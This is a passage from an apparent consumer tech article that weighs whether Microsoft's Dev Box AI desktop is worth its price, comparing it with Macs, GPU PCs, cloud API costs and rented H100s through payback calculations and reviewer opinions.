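AMD's own desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, was priced at $3,999 in June (Khullar, 2026, *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*), though the price may have risen since. GMKtec's machine uses the same family of chips, and a model should generate text nearly as fast on it as on the Dev Box. The extra $2,350 for the Dev Box therefore mostly pays for CUDA and much faster processing of long prompts. Both matter to someone who fine-tunes models or runs coding agents, but someone who chats with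 a model using short prompts would hardly notice.

Apple's Mac Studio may be the Dev Box's most serious rival for running models. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) lists starting prices of $2,499 with the M5 Max chip and $5,499 with the M5 Ultra. The Ultra has twice as many cores as the Max and probably twice the memory bandwidth, which would be about four times the Dev Box's. Both chips have circuits for AI arithmetic in each graphics core, which should help them process long prompts.

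Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found that the Ultra outpaced DGX Spark. The Ultra's 96 GB of memory can hold gpt-oss-120b, but the 83 GB Nemotron 3 Super would be a tight fit. Moving up to 256 GB, the next option, brings the price to $9,499. Dent (2026), in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, thought an $11,299 version was worth its premium over the M5 Max only for select buyers, and AppleInsider, in *M5 Max Mac Studio review* (2026), preferred the M5 Max for most users. At $25 per gigabyte of extra memory, an M5 Max with 128 GB would cost roughly $5,000, but no Mac can run CUDA.

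One alternative is **a PC with a large graphics card**, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has 96 GB of memory that is about six times as fast as the Dev Box's. The card sold for about $8,500 in 2025, before the latest memory price increases, so a complete PC would now cost at least $10,000. The card alone uses up to 600 W. A small company with several people sharing one machine might still get more work for its money from this card than from two Dev Boxes.

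### When does it beat a cloud provider?

Microsoft advertises the Dev Box as a way to "reduce per-token API costs and cloud compute fees". How much it saves depends on how many hours the machine works:

years to repay = (price − resale value) ÷ (cloud bill avoided per year − electricity per year).

The fairest comparison is with paying a provider to run the same model. Providers' prices vary and change often, so the examples below use round figures rather than December 2026 quotes. They assume that a provider charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which was typical in 2025. They also assume that electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, the whole computer uses 150 W when busy, and the owner never sells it.

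At 40 tokens per second, close to the measured speed of this model on a GB10, a machine that never stopped would write

40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion tokens a year.

Each year, the provider would charge $757 and electricity would cost $237. The owner would therefore save $520 a year and need 11.5 years to recover the $6,000.

Most work also involves processing input, which takes time on the Dev Box and costs money in the cloud. Microsoft's own coding model, which is similar in size to gpt-oss-120b, processes roughly 1,000 input tokens per second on this chip. If a task has ten new input tokens for each output token, each output token takes 0.035 seconds, including the time to process the input. In a year, the machine could process 9 billion input tokens and generate 900 million output tokens. That would cost about $1,890 in the cloud, so the machine would pay for itself in 3.6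 years.

Coding agents can save more because they send their entire history to the model again at every step. Suppose each step has 50,000 old tokens, 2,000 new ones and an answer of 500. If the old tokens are in its KV cache, the Dev Box reads only the new ones. The step takes about 19 seconds if the long history slows writing to 30 tokens per second. A cloud provider usually charges for the old tokens, often at a discount. With a 50% discount, the step would cost $0.00435, mostly for text the model had already read. Running these steps nonstop for a year at the Dev Box's pace would cost about $7,350 in the cloud.

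| Work | Nonstop | 2,000 hours a year | 500 hours a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One request, writing only | 11.5 years | 51 years | 202 years |
| One request, ten input tokens per output token | 3.6 years | 16 years | 63 years |
| Agent with a 50,000-token history | 10 months | 3.7 years | 15 years |
| 64 requests at once, writing only | 1.8 years | 8 years | 32 years |

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, but few developers would keep the graphics processor busy for all of them. An agent often waits for a test to finish or for a person to answer. The 500-hour column, which assumes two hours of computing per working day, is probably closer to normal use.

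The agent's payback time also depends on the provider's discount on old tokens. At 2,000 hours a year, it would rise from 3.7 to 13 years if the discount were 90% instead of 50%. This discount is worth looking up first when considering a Dev Box for agents, because it can matter more than the price of output.

The last row uses the peak of 186 tokens per second that Bhimani and colleagues measured on a GB10 machine. The row does not count the prompts, so the true payback time would be shorter. Few individuals have 64 requests waiting at all hours, but a company might if it needs to classify millions of documents or generate training examples overnight. The company would also need efficient serving software such as vLLM.

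The table below gives the Dev Box's cost per million output tokens over three years, which you can compare with current prices. The cost includes electricity and covers only generating output, not processing prompts.

| Hours of use a year | One request | 64 requests at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8,760 (nonstop) | $1.77 | $0.38 |
| 2,000 | $7.13 | $1.53 |
| 500 | $28 | $6.01 |

Cloud prices also tend to fall, while the buyer pays for the Dev Box up front. If cloud prices halved every year, total savings before electricity could never exceed twice the first year's, so the owner would have to save at least $3,000 in the first year to recover the $6,000 price. Among the examples above, only the nonstop agent and the nonstop batch of 64 requests would save that much.

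### Is it cheaper than renting a GPU for fine-tuning?

Developers can rent an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. It typically cost $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, so $3 is a reasonable assumption. In practice, an H100 performs about 400 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic, while tests of a GB10 imply about 55. An hour on the H100 therefore replaces about seven hours on the Dev Box.

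Fine-tuning a 70B model with QLoRA on 10 million tokens would take the Dev Box 14 to 21 hours. The H100 would need two to three hours and cost $6 to $9. A developer would have to run well over 600 such jobs to spend $6,000 on the H100. On the Dev Box, that much training would take about 15,000 hours, or 20 months without a break.

Renting looks much worse for someone who needs a graphics processor available all day but uses it only occasionally. Experiments often work this way, because the developer runs something for two minutes and then spends twenty minutes working out why it failed. An H100 that stays on for eight hours on each of 250 working days costs

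8 × 250 × $3 = $6,000 a year,

which is the price of the Dev Box. The developer could rent a cheaper processor or shut it down between experiments, but setting it up again takes time. A sensible arrangement for many would be to debug a training program on the Dev Box and rent faster hardware for the final run.

### Can it replace a frontier model?

The savings look larger when compared with the cost of using the most expensive models. At the average costs Artificial Analysis measured, $6,000 would pay for 525 coding tasks with Claude Code at $11.42 each, or about 1,070 with Copilot Fusion at $5.59 each.

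A local model will fail at some of those tasks, however, and the developer saves nothing on a task that then has to go to the cloud. If the local model succeeded 70% of the time, the developer would have to try about 750 tasks locally to save $6,000 compared with Claude Code, which would take seven months at five tasks a day. Compared with Copilot Fusion, it would take about 1,530 tasks, or well over a year. These figures leave out electricity and the time spent spotting wrong answers.

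This comparison overstates the Dev Box's savings, because a cheap cloud model could also do many of the tasks that a local model can. A developer who uses Claude Opus to rename functions could switch to a cheaper cloud model without buying any hardware. The fair test is to spend a month using a cloud provider's version of the open-weight model that would run on the Dev Box. If the model handles the work, the bill is roughly what a Dev Box would save each month. If it doesn't, the developer has spent a few dollars to find that out before buying a $6,000 machine.

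### What do these sums leave out?

The low price of cloud services does not matter to an organisation that is not allowed to send its data to an outside provider, or to a laboratory without an internet connection. Their choice is between the Dev Box and other local machines.

Another benefit of the Dev Box is predictable bills. An agent stuck in a loop over a weekend can run up a large cloud bill, while on the Dev Box it would use about 65 cents of electricity a day. But most cloud services let users set spending limits, which are a much cheaper way to prevent this.

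Selling the machine for $3,000 after three years would halve every payback time in the first table. Some early DGX Spark buyers could perhaps sell theirs at a profit, because they paid $3,999 and the memory shortage has since raised the price of a new one to $6,995. Dev Box buyers are paying a price already raised by the shortage, so if memory becomes cheap again, a used Dev Box will lose value quickly.

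The Dev Box's price may fall faster than its usefulness. Later chips will be faster, but the same hardware can do more as new open-weight models come out. Microsoft's local coding model did not exist when the company announced the Dev Box.

For a company, the developer's time probably matters more than any of this. If the company keeps the machine for three years and doesn't resell it, it costs $2,000 a year. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, the Dev Box needs to save only 20 hours a year to cover that. But slow answers, failed local attempts and missing Windows on Arm software could waste just as many hours.

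### Who should buy one?

Reviewers of other machines with this chip mostly liked the hardware and disliked the price. Bithrey (2026), in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, praised the ASUS desktop's local AI performance but noted the expense and an odd choice of ports. Tom's Guide, in *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks*, called the mini PC it tested "brilliant" but "wallet hell", and said most people don't need to pay extra for AI. Hunt and Bowden thought the ASUS machine's significantly higher price offset its extra performance. These verdicts apply only partly to the Dev Box, which is cheaper than at least one rival RTX Spark desktop but has a lower power limit than the ASUS.

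Udinmwen (2026) went through reviews of the Surface Laptop Ultra in *'It's a beast, but not at everything'* and concluded that its buyers need to be big fans of local AI. That applies even more to the Dev Box, a desktop with no screen or battery.

Older opinions on DGX Spark are still useful. Tom's Hardware recommended it as a complete set of tools for local AI but found it expensive for anyone who would not use all of them. Geerling thought it was poor value for people who just want to run language models on a small desktop. He wrote that in December 2025, when DGX Spark cost far less than the Dev Box does now, so his criticism applies more strongly today.

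The Dev Box best suits a professional who uses CUDA most days, moves between Windows and Linux tools, and would otherwise keep a rented graphics processor running. It also makes sense for a company that has to keep its data in-house and already manages Windows PCs, and for a developer of Windows AI software who needs to test on RTX Spark. Someone with a large, steady supply of batch work could justify buying one on savings alone, but should first compare the Dev Box with a faster graphics card.

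A hobbyist who runs a model for an hour in the evening will almost certainly never recover the price. Someone who wants a private chatbot can buy GMKtec's machine, which generates text at a similar speed, for $2,350 less, and a developer who wants the fastest text generation for about $6,000 should look at the M5 Ultra. For people who work entirely in Linux, a GB10 machine avoids the trouble of WSL 2, though it will probably cost more. In a review of MSI's desktop, Kampman asked readers how much they would give up for Windows. Anyone without a clear answer has little reason to choose the Dev Box.
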